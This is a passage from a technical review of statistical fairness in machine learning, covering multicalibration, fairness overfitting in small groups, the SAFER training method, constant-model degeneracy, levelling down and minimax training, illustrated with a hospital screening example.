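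2. Choose groups that stop errors from cancelling. For any predicted value, the types whose true risk is lower are at one end of the staircase and the types whose risk is higher are at the other. Combinations of a few groups can approximate every such split. A model that is calibrated on all the groups must therefore be close to the true risk for most types.
3. Use the model to recover the hidden pattern. Distinguishing two risks that differ by ε takes about 1/ε² patients of that type. There are about 1/ε types, so the total is about 1/ε³.

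The second step fails without the groups. A model that predicted the overall average for every patient would be calibrated, because its overestimates and underestimates would cancel, but its predictions would contain no information about the pattern.

Multicalibration needs even more data when a model predicts several related quantities. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, use the example of a hospital that predicts each patient's expected length of stay, how much it might vary, and how likely a very long stay is compared with a very short one. These quantities have to be calibrated together. Suppose one patient will certainly stay one day and another will certainly stay two. The variance is zero for each patient but not for the pair, so predictions of variance alone cannot be right for each patient and also for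 the pair. For k linked quantities, with k at least 2, the number of samples needed grows as ε^−(k + 2), where ε is the allowed error. The exponent is −4 for a mean and a measure of spread, and −5 for the hospital's three quantities. The argument is the same, except that there are now about 1/ε^k types of patient to tell apart.

### Measuring multicalibration

Like the largest gap in miss rates, the calibration error of the worst group is often mostly noise. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that allows for this:

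1. Sort a group's members by predicted probability and keep a running total of observed outcomes minus predictions, divided by the size of the group.
2. Take the distance between the highest and lowest points of the running total. This is the Kuiper metric, and it avoids the choice of score bands.
3. Divide it by the standard deviation that the final total would have if every prediction were right.
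4. Take the largest result over all groups, and multiply it by the standard deviation for the whole population to return to the original scale.

They tested the measure on a survey of 134,094 Californian households, with a model that predicted whether a household had a tablet computer. The groups were up to 1,000 random subdivisions of the test data, some with as few as 10 households. They then recalibrated the model with isotonic regression, which fits one rising curve from predicted to observed rates for the whole population.

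| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population, Kuiper metric | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Worst group, adjusted for noise | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Worst group, not adjusted | 0.407 | 0.535 |

Recalibration seems to have made the model worse when the measure is not adjusted for noise. Noise alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an average of about 0.19 in the group that produced the figure of 0.535, and that group was the worst of up to 1,000. Guy and colleagues found the same problem in all 72 of their comparisons and call the unadjusted measure "completely useless".

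The adjusted measure has its own bias, toward large groups. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of group size, so a group with 2% of the population must be about seven times as badly calibrated as the whole population to get the same result. Before recalibration, the two adjusted figures in the table are identical because the worst "group" was the whole population. Guy and colleagues accept this bias, arguing that users normally fix large problems first. An auditor mainly concerned about a small group should check that group's own figure as well as the maximum.

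Weighting by the square root of group mass is a compromise between the two definitions above. The next table shows how far off a group's predictions could be under each rule if the limit were 0.01.

| Group mass | No weighting | Square root of mass | Full weighting by mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 1.4 points | 2 points |
| 2% | 1 point | 7 points | 50 points |
| 0.8% | 1 point | 11 points | no limit |

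Only square-root weighting makes each group's tolerance proportional to its sampling noise. Small groups fail by chance without weighting, while full weighting tolerates large violations in them. The square root is therefore a sensible default for comparing groups, although a tolerance of 7 points does not protect a group with a base rate of 2%.

### Rare outcomes and proportional multicalibration

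Proportional multicalibration, which La Cava and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the tolerance relative to the predicted risk. According to Guy and colleagues, this amounts to weighting each person by one divided by their prediction, so a patient with a predicted risk of 2% counts 25 times as much as one with a predicted risk of 50%. A fixed tolerance of 5 percentage points allows a model to predict 2% for patients whose true risk is 6%, whereas a relative tolerance of 10% requires their true risk to be between about 1.8% and 2.2%.

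La Cava and colleagues also suggest a version with a floor, which gives all predictions below a chosen value the same weight. Like the floor on ratios of error rates, this stops values close to zero from having almost unlimited influence.

This definition suits rare outcomes much better than a fixed tolerance, but it needs far more data. Estimating a 2% rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 19,000 people, including about 380 positives. With only 8 positives, the hospital can estimate the small group's base rate only to within about 70% of its value, even before splitting the group by predicted risk.

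### Multicalibration in practice

The largest reported use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm, MCGrad, that the company applies to hundreds of models. Users choose the attributes to protect but don't have to list any groups. The algorithm fits decision trees to the existing model's errors, using that model's predictions as an extra input. Each leaf of a tree is a set of people with similar attributes and predictions, much like a score cell. Because a correction in one place can cause errors elsewhere, MCGrad repeats the process on its own output, sometimes more than 20 times.

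Two rules limit overfitting. The algorithm holds back part of the data and stops when another round would worsen predictions on that part. If the first round would already worsen them, it returns the original model. It also creates a leaf only if the sum of p(1 − p) over its members is at least 20, where p is each member's current predicted risk. When risks are low, this means slightly more than 20 expected positives. The hospital's small group has 8, so it could never have a leaf to itself, and any correction to its predictions would come from a leaf shared with other patients.

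Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, using a version of the measure that Guy and colleagues proposed. The table shows the average reduction in multicalibration error compared with the original model. The "listed groups" column covers fewer than 15 groups per dataset, and the other column covers a large set of automatically generated groups.

| Method | Generated groups | Listed groups |
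|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| An earlier method that also uses decision trees | 12% | 51% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' loop | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The reductions on generated groups were smallest on the two smallest datasets, at 3% with 11,079 records and 4% with 30,000. The largest reduction was 93%, on a dataset with 3.2 million records. The measure reflects both the size of the miscalibration and the strength of the evidence for it, so small datasets leave less room for improvement. Even so, the pattern suggests that a hospital with 20,000 records would not gain much.

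In live use at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method in 24 of 27 randomized comparisons. On another internal platform, it improved the overall calibration of 86% of 120 models. In the worst tenth of those models, however, calibration error rose by at least 8%, and in the worst tenth of a later batch of 65, it rose by at least 26%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and attribute most of them to engineers' mistakes in choosing the training and test data. All these production figures are for whole populations, so they are good evidence that MCGrad improves models but not that it helps small groups.

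According to Tax and colleagues, Hansen and colleagues found in *When is multicalibration post-processing necessary?* (2024) that isotonic regression often does as well as algorithms designed for multicalibration, and that users may have to give up some predictive performance to get multicalibration. Tax and colleagues reject both conclusions based on their results with MCGrad, but their own table partly supports the first. On generated groups, isotonic regression did about as well as the earlier tree method and better than the original loop, but on listed groups it did much worse than either. The benefit of a specialised algorithm therefore depends on the algorithm and on whether the user can name the groups that matter.

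The hospital has only 400 positives, so isotonic regression is the safer choice. It fits one curve to all the patients and cannot overfit the small group. It also cannot correct an error that affects only that group, so the hospital should compare the group's predicted and observed numbers of positives. If the model predicts 8 positives, any observed count from 3 to 14 is consistent with correct predictions. A count of 15 or more would be good evidence that the model underestimates the group's risk, but the hospital could not tell which predictions were too low.

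## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy noisy constraints?

When training penalises measured gaps between groups, a model can often close them by changing its decisions about a few people in the small groups. The gap then returns on new data, which researchers call fairness overfitting. The problem is worst when groups are small and models are flexible. One recent method avoids much of it by ignoring gaps that chance could explain, but this also means ignoring most real disparities in small groups.

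### How training fits noise

Suppose the hospital trains its model on data like its test set, with 200 positives in the large group and 8 in the small one. The model misses 40 of the 200 and 3 of the 8, so the gap in miss rates is 17.5 points. Catching one more patient in the small group cuts the gap to 5 points. The model would have to miss 25 more patients in the large group to cut the gap by the same amount. A penalty on the gap therefore acts almost entirely on the model's predictions for a few individuals.

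The model can catch that one patient by learning something peculiar to their record, such as a rare combination of drugs, that the next eight positives are unlikely to share.

The penalty can also do direct harm. When a fair model happens to catch all eight of the small group's positives, the gap is 20 points in the group's favour. A penalty that applies in both directions is smallest when the model misses two of the eight, so training would reward the model for missing two sick patients it had caught, to remove a gap that arose by chance.

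Flexible models make it easier to satisfy a constraint by luck because training can choose from more candidates. The chance is high even with only ten candidates, far fewer than a neural network can represent. If each has a true miss rate of 40% in the small group, twice the large group's rate, each has a 30% chance of meeting the 10-point difference constraint in the training data. If their errors on the eight patients are also independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will meet it.

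### Early experiments

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues at Google ran into the problem when they developed methods for training with constraints. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), they trained a model to predict income from the Adult census data. They required its sensitivity among Black people, white people, women and men to be at least 95% of the overall figure. To measure sensitivity among Black people, they had 345 positives in the training data, 42 in the validation data (used to choose training settings) and 179 in the test data. The table shows the largest shortfall in any group, for an ordinary model and for one trained with their main method.

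| Data | Ordinary model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Validation | 6.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Test | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |

The constraint had no benefit on new data. The validation result looked reassuring, but it came from only 42 positives, which at a sensitivity of, say, 60% gives a standard error of 7.6 points. Even the test figure has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Cotter and colleagues also tried eleven other versions of constrained training on this dataset, and all reduced the shortfall in the test data, so the main method's result may have been bad luck.

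Another of their experiments had more constraints and less data. The model had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business, and its sensitivity had to reach 95% in each of 16 countries. Three further constraints compared or protected chains and independent businesses. There were 11,560 training examples, with very few from some countries. The main method met every constraint in the training data, but its worst shortfall in the test data was 9 points. The constraints still helped, since the ordinary model's worst shortfall was 24 points.

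Part of the 9-point shortfall may be sampling error in the test. If each country had 50 positives and the model's true sensitivity were 95% everywhere, the worst of the 16 countries would fall about 6 points short on average. The problem nearly disappeared with more data. In a search-filtering task with about 1.3 million training examples, the same method met its constraints in training and exceeded the limit by only 1.3 points in the test.

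### Does held-out data help?

An obvious remedy is to calculate the penalty on data that the model does not otherwise learn from. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tried this in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) with a model that detects five conditions on chest X-rays. They measured how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the test data, the average gap between men and women was 0.047 without a penalty. The table shows the gap with three penalties.

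| Quantity the penalty tried to equalise | Penalty on training data | Penalty on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction loss | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Error rates | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| Selection rates | 0.076 | 0.054 |

All three penalties on held-out data left a larger gap than training without a penalty. Only the loss penalty on training data reduced the gap, and for one condition it widened the gaps between age groups. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted the held-out data as well, but their figures are weak evidence for this because the test set had only 234 images. The gap in the held-out data also rose, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010, which suggests, as they point out, that the penalties were poor substitutes for the gap that mattered.

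Their face recognition experiment is more convincing. They changed a model's training so that it would separate women's faces more clearly. On new photos of people in the training data, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photos of people the model had never seen, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. The change had improved how the model handled the women in its training data, but not women in general.

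Held-out data give an unbiased estimate of a gap as long as nobody uses them to change the model. If training responds to the held-out gap thousands of times, those records become training data too. Holding data back also makes the hospital's main problem worse, because half of the small group's positives is four people, and each would move the miss rate by 25 points.

### When few people have group labels

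Some organisations have plenty of data but know the group membership of only a few people. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, tested this situation on the Adult data. They calculated the prediction error on all training records and the fairness penalty only on the few with group labels. Ordinary penalised training overfitted the penalty. Stopping early prevented this, but could also end training before the model had learned the prediction task properly.

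The result was hardly better than a trivial method, which takes an ordinary model and gives a randomly chosen share of people the favourable outcome regardless of their records. Penalised training easily beat that method when everyone had a group label.

Their alternative separates the two tasks. It first trains a model on all the data without a penalty, then freezes it and trains a small correction:

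final score = original score + correction

The correction can be as simple as a linear formula, which makes it much less able to single out individuals. With few group labels, this approach achieved similarly small gaps in false alarm rates with lower prediction error, while the two approaches performed about equally well when given full labels. A linear correction still responds to noise. If the hospital used one, eight patients would determine how the correction treated the small group, although it could not easily change the decision about only one of them.

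### What determines the gap on new data

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this failure by measuring the fairness generalisation error, which is the fairness gap expected on new data minus the gap in the training data, averaged over possible training sets. It compares ordinary training with three kinds of fairness penalty on the COMPAS data, with groups defined by sex. All four methods had a clear generalisation error, which was largest when there were few training records. Some penalties reduced the error slightly, but others increased it, in some cases to twice that of ordinary training.

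They also proved upper limits on the error. For a gap in selection rates between two groups of n₀ and n₁ people, the simplest limit is

√(n/2 × I) × [1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)]

where n is the total number of people, and the group sizes are treated as fixed. I is the mutual information between the model and its training data, which measures how much the finished model reveals about the records behind it. A model that memorises individuals has a high I, and one that ignores the data has an I of zero.

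The bracket is smallest when the groups are the same size. If I is the same, the limit for the hospital's groups of 10,000 and 400 is nearly seven times as high as for two groups of 5,200. When the constraint concerns error rates, the limit depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome, which here is the small group's eight positives. This limit is about 14 × √I, but the gap in miss rates plus the gap in false alarm rates, which it limits, can never exceed 2. The limit would therefore be informative only if the model had learned almost nothing from the data.

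Laakom and colleagues therefore derived tighter versions. These pair each training record with a similar one left out of training, and measure how much the difference in unfairness between the two sets reveals about which set the model was trained on. On COMPAS, the resulting limit rose and fell closely with the actual error. The limit is useful for comparing training methods, but it applies to the average over many training sets, not to any single model.

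Because unequal group sizes raise the limit, they also tried balancing the small batches of records that neural networks learn from, drawing half of each batch from each group. The next table shows the gap in selection rates between men and women in the COMPAS test data.

| Fairness penalty | 250 training records | 2,500 training records |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 → 0.042 | 0.026 → 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 → 0.059 | 0.098 → 0.008 |
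| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 → 0.106 | 0.136 → 0.126 |

Balanced batches helped in every case, but for two of the three penalties they helped much less when data were scarce. The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the limit depends on group sizes in the whole training set, which balancing the batches doesn't change. A more likely reason is that each batch gives a steadier measurement of the gap. If the hospital balanced its batches, the same eight positives would appear more often.

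### SAFER: penalising only what chance cannot explain

All of these penalties treat a gap of 20 points among eight people the same as one among 8,000. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes SAFER, a training method that distinguishes the two. It is based on the significant excess, the measure described earlier that counts only the distance from zero to a gap's confidence interval. The intervals come from Ferrara and colleagues' size-adaptive test.

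Training cannot use this measure directly. A decision is either yes or no, so a tiny change to the model usually changes nothing, and the training procedure gets no indication of which direction is better. SAFER approximates the measure as follows:

1. **Count decisions softly.** Each person counts as a number between 0 and 1 that rises steeply as their score crosses the decision threshold. Average scores would not do. If one group's scores were all 0.49 and another's all 0.51, the averages would differ by 2 points but the selection rates by 100.
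2. **Measure the evidence.** For each group, compare how well the counts fit two separate rates, one for the group and one for everyone else, with how well they fit a single shared rate. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is the likelihood-ratio statistic, Λ. Its square root works roughly like a number of standard errors.
3. **Apply the gate.** Penalise only the part of the gap above a threshold of 1.96 × gap/√Λ. If √Λ is below 1.96, the gap is under the threshold and the penalty is close to zero.
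4. **Add a small ungated term.** This is 0.003 times the average of √Λ over all groups.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the sum of the gated penalty and the ungated term. In the hospital's case, suppose the model misses 40 of the large group's 200 positives. If it also misses three of the small group's eight, √Λ is 1.1 and the gate stays shut. The gate opens at five misses, where √Λ is 2.6.

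### Why not use the Wald statistic?

The seemingly simpler Wald statistic, which is the gap divided by its estimated standard error, fails in small groups for the same reason as the Wald interval. If the model misses none of the small group's eight positives, the Wald statistic is 7.1, while √Λ is 1.9. When a version of the method used the Wald statistic in tests on the Adult data, groups whose standard error collapsed this way made up 2.7% of the total but produced 99% of the penalty.

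Training can also lower the statistic by increasing the standard error instead of reducing the gap. Suppose the soft counts give miss rates of 1% among the small group's eight positives and 15% among the large group's 200. The gap is 14 points and the Wald statistic is 3.2. If the rates rose to 30% and 50%, the gap would grow to 20 points, but the statistic would fall to 1.2, because rates near 50% are noisier. A penalty on the statistic would therefore favour the second model, even though it is much worse.

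The likelihood ratio alone doesn't remove this danger, since √Λ also falls in the example, from 1.4 to 1.1. SAFER's main protection is to hold the threshold in step 3 fixed while it calculates each update, so the gated penalty can push the model only towards a smaller gap. The threshold is recalculated afterwards and could still rise over many updates, but its average fell slightly in the training runs. The ungated term lacks this protection, though its weight is small.

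The ungated term is there because the gate closes gradually. At the threshold, the gate halves the push to reduce a gap, and at 5 points below the threshold it leaves less than 1% of that push. Without the ungated term, gaps under a strong penalty shrink to near the threshold and then stop improving. On COMPAS, the average significant excess stayed at about 0.06 without the term and fell to 0.018 with it.

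In practice, the Wald version did not perform much worse overall. At similar prediction losses, SAFER usually had a somewhat lower excess than the Wald version, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

### How well SAFER works

The hardest test trained on a tenth of the Adult data, or 4,522 records. These fell into 228 overlapping groups, defined by up to four attributes: race, sex, age and whether a person's native country was the US. The groups averaged 19.9 training records and 4.9 positives. Four other datasets had between 32 and 285 groups.

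The table shows the best (lowest) log loss each method achieved while at least halving an ordinary model's average significant excess, measured on gaps in sensitivity. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit | Taiwan Credit | US health coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.383 | 0.625 | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.520 |
| Penalty on squared gaps | 0.411 | 0.634 | 0.536 | 0.453 | 0.522 |
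| Better of two ratio-based penalties | 0.427 | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.462 | 0.524 |

SAFER came first on every dataset, but its lead was large only on Adult. On COMPAS, the squared-gap penalty almost halved the excess. Fairness still raised the loss, which was about 0.33 for an ordinary model in a smaller set of runs on Adult. The ranking depends partly on a measure that *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* introduces and that SAFER's training approximates. The other methods had different targets, so a comparison on raw gaps might be closer.

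German Credit gives the clearest evidence for the gate. With 500 training records in 32 groups, an ordinary model had almost no gaps that the data could confirm. SAFER kept the log loss at about 0.53 as λ rose to 20. Without the gate, the loss rose to 0.60 at λ = 5 and 0.69 at λ = 20, which is what a model gets by predicting 50% for everyone. Since 70% of the applicants were good credit risks, predicting 70% for everyone would have given 0.61, so at λ = 20 trying to reduce unconfirmed gaps had made the model worse than one that ignored the applicants' records.

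Removing the gate mattered less on the other datasets. It made no difference on COMPAS and did harm on Adult only when the penalty was strong. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also reports a simulation, with 34 small groups and one large one, to test whether the gate helps when some gaps are real. In 24 of the small groups, the model's sensitivity was 15 points lower by design. Some had about six positives in training and others had hundreds.

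Fairness overfitting was clear in the smallest of these groups. At similar prediction losses, the squared-gap penalty cut their average gap by 9.0 points in the training data but by only 3.7 in the test data. SAFER cut it by 9.8 points in the training data and 7.1 in the test data. In the largest of the 24, SAFER also left a smaller excess than training without the gate, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant. All these models were much less accurate than those trained ordinarily, with log losses around 0.46 compared with 0.36.

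### What the gate leaves uncorrected

The gate gives almost no correction to either a chance gap or a real gap that the data are too thin to confirm, because it cannot distinguish between them. In a related simulation with a real gap of 15 points, √Λ exceeded 1.96 for 9% of groups designed to have about 5 positives, 52% of those with 30 and 95% of those with 120. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* states this limit. A small group may still benefit from changes made for larger groups, as the smallest simulated groups did, but this is not guaranteed.

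The hospital's small group is well inside this range. The gate opens only if there are at least five misses, the same threshold as in the strict test described earlier. If the true miss rate were 40%, this would happen in only about 17% of samples. In the rest, SAFER would train nearly the same model as if the hospital had set no constraint for the group.

The gate can open by mistake too, and SAFER does not yet correct for the number of groups it tests. It also tests the same records the model learns from, so the usual 5% false alarm rate no longer holds.

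## When does a constraint lead to a constant model or make every group worse off?

A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies every difference constraint on selection and error rates. If the hospital flagged nobody, every group would have a selection rate of 0%, a false alarm rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%, so every gap would be zero. The gaps would also be zero if it flagged everyone. A limit on gaps therefore can't rule out a degenerate model, one that satisfies the constraint by largely ignoring its input. Only the rest of the training objective can, and that is usually some form of accuracy, which is poor at ruling out such models when the outcome is rare.

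### Why rare outcomes make a constant model cheap

A model that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time at a base rate of 1%, and 98% of the time at the hospital's base rate of 2%. Suppose the hospital's model flags 2,000 of the 20,000 patients and catches 320 of the 400 positives. It makes 1,680 false alarms and misses 80 positives, so its accuracy is 91.2%, lower than that of a model that always answers "no".

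Even without a fairness constraint, a constant model can be as accurate as any other. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, prove that if nobody's true risk exceeds 50%, no model is more accurate than one that always predicts "no". This can happen with a rare disease, where even high-risk patients may have a risk of only 10% or 20%.

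The usual fix is to penalise a miss more than a false alarm. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, gives an example with a penalty of 1 for every intervention and 5 for every missed one. With these penalties, the hospital's model would still do worse than flagging nobody, with a total of 2,400 against 2,000. The model does better only if the penalty for a miss is more than 6.25 times the penalty for a follow-up.

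A constraint can also make a constant model the best choice when it wouldn't be otherwise. Pinzón and colleagues give an example that amounts to 800 people in two equal groups. In group A, 300 people have a risk of 45% and 100 have a risk of 75%. In group B, 200 have a risk of 75% and 200 have a risk of 80%. The most accurate model flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. It classifies 69% of people correctly, but it misses 64% of the positives in group A and none in group B. If the miss rates must be equal, the most accurate model flags all 800 people and classifies 65% correctly. The risks are known exactly, so noise does not cause this result.

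They also prove that a fair model can beat the constant ones whenever every group has some people with a risk above 50% and some below. Group B doesn't meet this requirement because it has nobody below 50%. In screening for a rare condition, people above 50% are the ones likely to be missing, especially from a small group.

### The dilution argument

There is a simple way to shrink any gap. Follow the model with probability L, and otherwise give a fixed answer. If r is a group's selection or error rate under the model, and c is the rate that the fixed answer produces (0 or 1), then

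new rate = L × r + (1 − L) × c

The second term is the same for every group, so it cancels when we subtract one group's rate from another's. The new gap is L times the old one. If chance produces a gap of 0.4 and the tolerance is 0.05, L has to fall to one eighth.

At the hospital, diluting the model this much with "always no" would cut the number of positives it catches from 320 of 400 to 40. Its accuracy would rise from 91% to 97%, and it would also score better on the gap.

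Dilution is always possible, but an optimiser may find a repair that adds less error. Suppose the 40-point gap arose because the model missed 45 of the large group's 200 positives and five of the small group's eight. Flagging a random 56% of the small group's unflagged patients, about 200 people, would cut the expected gap to 5 points without changing the large group's predictions. Lowering the small group's threshold would also leave the large group unchanged, and it should need fewer extra flags because it adds the riskiest patients first.

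Repairing a small group separately reduces overall accuracy only slightly because it affects few people. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this for data corrupted by an adversary. An adversary who controls 1% of the records can shift the measured selection rate by up to 34 points in a group with 2% of the population, but by only 2 points in a group with half of it. The paper proves that if each group can have its own dilution, a constraint on selection rates reduces accuracy only in proportion to the share of corrupted records. For a constraint on miss rates, the loss can grow with the square root of that share. Random sampling noise also distorts small groups most. The analysis assumes that positives aren't too rare (the paper suggests at least one person in 20), so it doesn't cover the hospital.

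Separate repairs aren't always possible. In credit and insurance, the law may forbid a model to use group membership. A second constraint can also rule out separate repairs. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies models that must equalise one error rate across groups and stay calibrated in each. If nobody can improve the model for the worse-served group, the best solution is to replace the predictions for randomly chosen members of the other group with that group's base rate.

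Pleiss and colleagues measure misses as the average of one minus the predicted risk among positives. Suppose this is 60% in the hospital's large group and 80% in the small one. Giving everyone a risk of 2% would raise the large group's figure to 98%, so closing the gap means replacing (80 − 60)/(98 − 60), or 53%, of the large group's predictions with 2%, which does nothing for the small group. They themselves call the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory".

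### Ratios respond differently

Mixing in "always no" doesn't help a model meet a ratio constraint on selection rates, because it multiplies every group's rate by L and leaves their ratio unchanged. Mixing in "always yes" does help, because it also adds the same amount to each rate, which moves the ratio towards one. For miss rates, the two effects are swapped.

| Constraint | Mixing in "always no" | Mixing in "always yes" |
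|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates or miss rates | gap shrinks | gap shrinks |
| Ratio of selection rates | no change | moves towards 1 |
| Ratio of miss rates | moves towards 1 | no change |
| Ratio of sensitivities | no change | moves towards 1 |

Suppose the hospital's model misses 20% of positives in the large group and 40% in the small one, and the ratio of the two miss rates may not exceed 1.25. If the hospital follows the model for 62.5% of patients, chosen at random, and answers "no" for the rest, the miss rates rise to 50% and 62.5%. The ratio is now exactly 1.25, but the hospital misses many more positives in both groups.

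When an outcome is rare, a model loses little accuracy by always predicting "no". Moving toward that prediction can satisfy a constraint on the ratio of groups' miss rates, because the ratio approaches 1 as every group's miss rate approaches 1. A constraint on the ratio of sensitivities or selection rates prevents this. Those ratios can still improve if the model flags more cases, as happened with Narla's farm loan model, but at a low base rate the extra flags greatly reduce accuracy.

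### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term levelling down for closing a gap by making a better-served group, or everyone, worse off without helping anybody. They imagine a lung cancer model that misses more Black patients than white ones. The developers can first flag more of the Black patients the model is unsure about, which finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which finds no additional cancers.

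Training takes the second step because changing a few uncertain decisions in each group loses less accuracy than closing the whole gap by flagging more Black patients. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the prediction is least certain, and each group has a limited number of patients with such predictions. Flagging enough Black patients to close the gap would therefore mean changing decisions based on more certain predictions.

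Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups closed partly because the better-off group's rate got worse. The standard reports would not show this, because they give only the gap between the groups' rates.

The outcome can be worse when a model can't tell the groups apart or when developers choose the model badly. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review by Zietlow and colleagues of fairness methods in computer vision, most of which lowered average sensitivity in every group. None of the methods used held-out data to measure error rates, so the gaps between groups probably shrank because the models got worse overall.

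Levelling down also occurs in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to show ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing more evenly across groups. The system improved the settlement's compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement set no minimum for the total number of views.

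Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in a few situations:

- **Equality is the only goal**, either because someone values it above everything else or because a law or policy demands it.
- **It removes an entrenched advantage.** A college that can't afford to fund women's sports at the level of its most favoured men's teams may have to cut the men's budget.
- **It is a form of protest.** Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry.

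They think these reasons rarely apply to machine learning, and they are surely right about cancer screening, since missing a man's cancer does not help women. Their view is less clearly right when capacity is limited. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that scarce resources can require some levelling down. If the hospital can follow up only 2,000 patients, flagging more people in one group means flagging fewer in another.

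Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for every group instead of limiting the gap between groups. *OxonFair* applies one to a dataset of skin conditions, requiring a sensitivity of at least 70% in each group. In the hospital's small group, this means catching at least six of the eight positives, which the fair model does about 80% of the time. When the model falls short by chance, training can flag more people in the small group, and missing positives in the large group would not help meet the constraint.

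The floor usually reduces accuracy more than a gap constraint that produces the same degree of equality. Flagging everyone also satisfies the floor, so the hospital would need a limit on alarms. The floor also has to be absolute. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a rule comparing groups by the share of members above some threshold can still level down, because lowering that share in every group may satisfy the rule.

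### Differential fairness and its alternative

Intersectional groups make levelling down harder to notice. Differential fairness limits only a log ratio between groups, so it doesn't measure how good their performance is. *Fair Without Leveling Down* compares a model whose sensitivity runs from 50% in the worst group to 60% in the best with one that runs from 65% to 95%. Every group could be better off with the second model, but differential fairness ranks the first as fairer because its score is lower (0.18 versus 0.38).

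Harming the best-off group also barely lowers overall accuracy, because the group is small. In one of the hospital's 120 cells, cutting sensitivity from 95% to 60% means about one more missed patient out of 400.

The proposed alternative adds a term for absolute performance:

unfairness = α × worst group's error rate + (1 − α) × relative term

The weight α runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the default. The idea is sound, but the printed formula has a mistake. Its relative term is the best group's error rate divided by the worst group's, which is highest when the groups are equal. With α at 0.5, a model with a 40% error rate in both groups scores 0.70, and one with rates of 40% and 10% scores 0.33, so the model with unequal error rates gets the better (lower) score. Using one minus the ratio would fix this. The published scores match the uncorrected formula, so the groups' error rates are better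 evidence than the scores.

The next table shows false alarm rates for models that detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, with groups defined by four attributes.

| Method | How it works | Best group | Worst group | Differential fairness score (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | maximises accuracy | 8% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Adversarial | penalises features that reveal the attributes | 7% | 32% | 0.31 |
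| INLP | removes information about the attributes | 9% | 34% | 0.32 |
| FairGrad | reweights groups during training | 14% | 39% | 0.34 |
| Fair MixUp | blends examples from different groups | 8% | 37% | 0.38 |

FairGrad raised the false alarm rate in both the best and the worst group, yet its differential fairness score improved slightly. Only the increase in the best group clearly exceeds the variation between runs. *Fair Without Leveling Down* also counts INLP as levelling down here because the best group lost one point, which is a harsh standard given that the worst group gained two.

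INLP's results on hate speech are more worrying, because sensitivity fell from 77% to 38% for the worst group and from 96% to 73% for the best. The worst group's false alarm rate also fell, from 47% to 38%, and the differential fairness score for false alarms improved from 0.44 to 0.28, so an auditor who checked only false alarms would have seen an improvement. Together, these results look like a partial shift towards always predicting "no", although the false alarm results varied widely between runs.

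The methods also helped less as the number of groups grew. On the celebrity photographs, with one attribute, the best method improved the worst group's result by 26 points over ordinary training. With four attributes, only one method improved it, by 3 points.

### Minimax training

Minimax training drops the gap altogether and minimises the error of the worst group. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, relate it to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. An earlier paper by Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), *Minimax Group Fairness*, gives an algorithm:

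1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Train a model that minimises the weighted sum of the groups' error rates.
3. Multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its error rate.
4. Repeat many times. The final model picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction.

No group has a higher error rate under an exact minimax solution than under a model that equalises errors. The equal-error model gives every group the same rate, and the minimax solution has the lowest possible worst-group rate, so its worst rate can't be higher. On the COMPAS data, Diana, Gill and colleagues found that equalising errors across race and sex gave every group an error rate of 38% to 39%. Minimax training lowered the worst group's rate to about 32.5% and others to as low as 29.5%, so equalising errors made every group worse off, at least on the training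 data.

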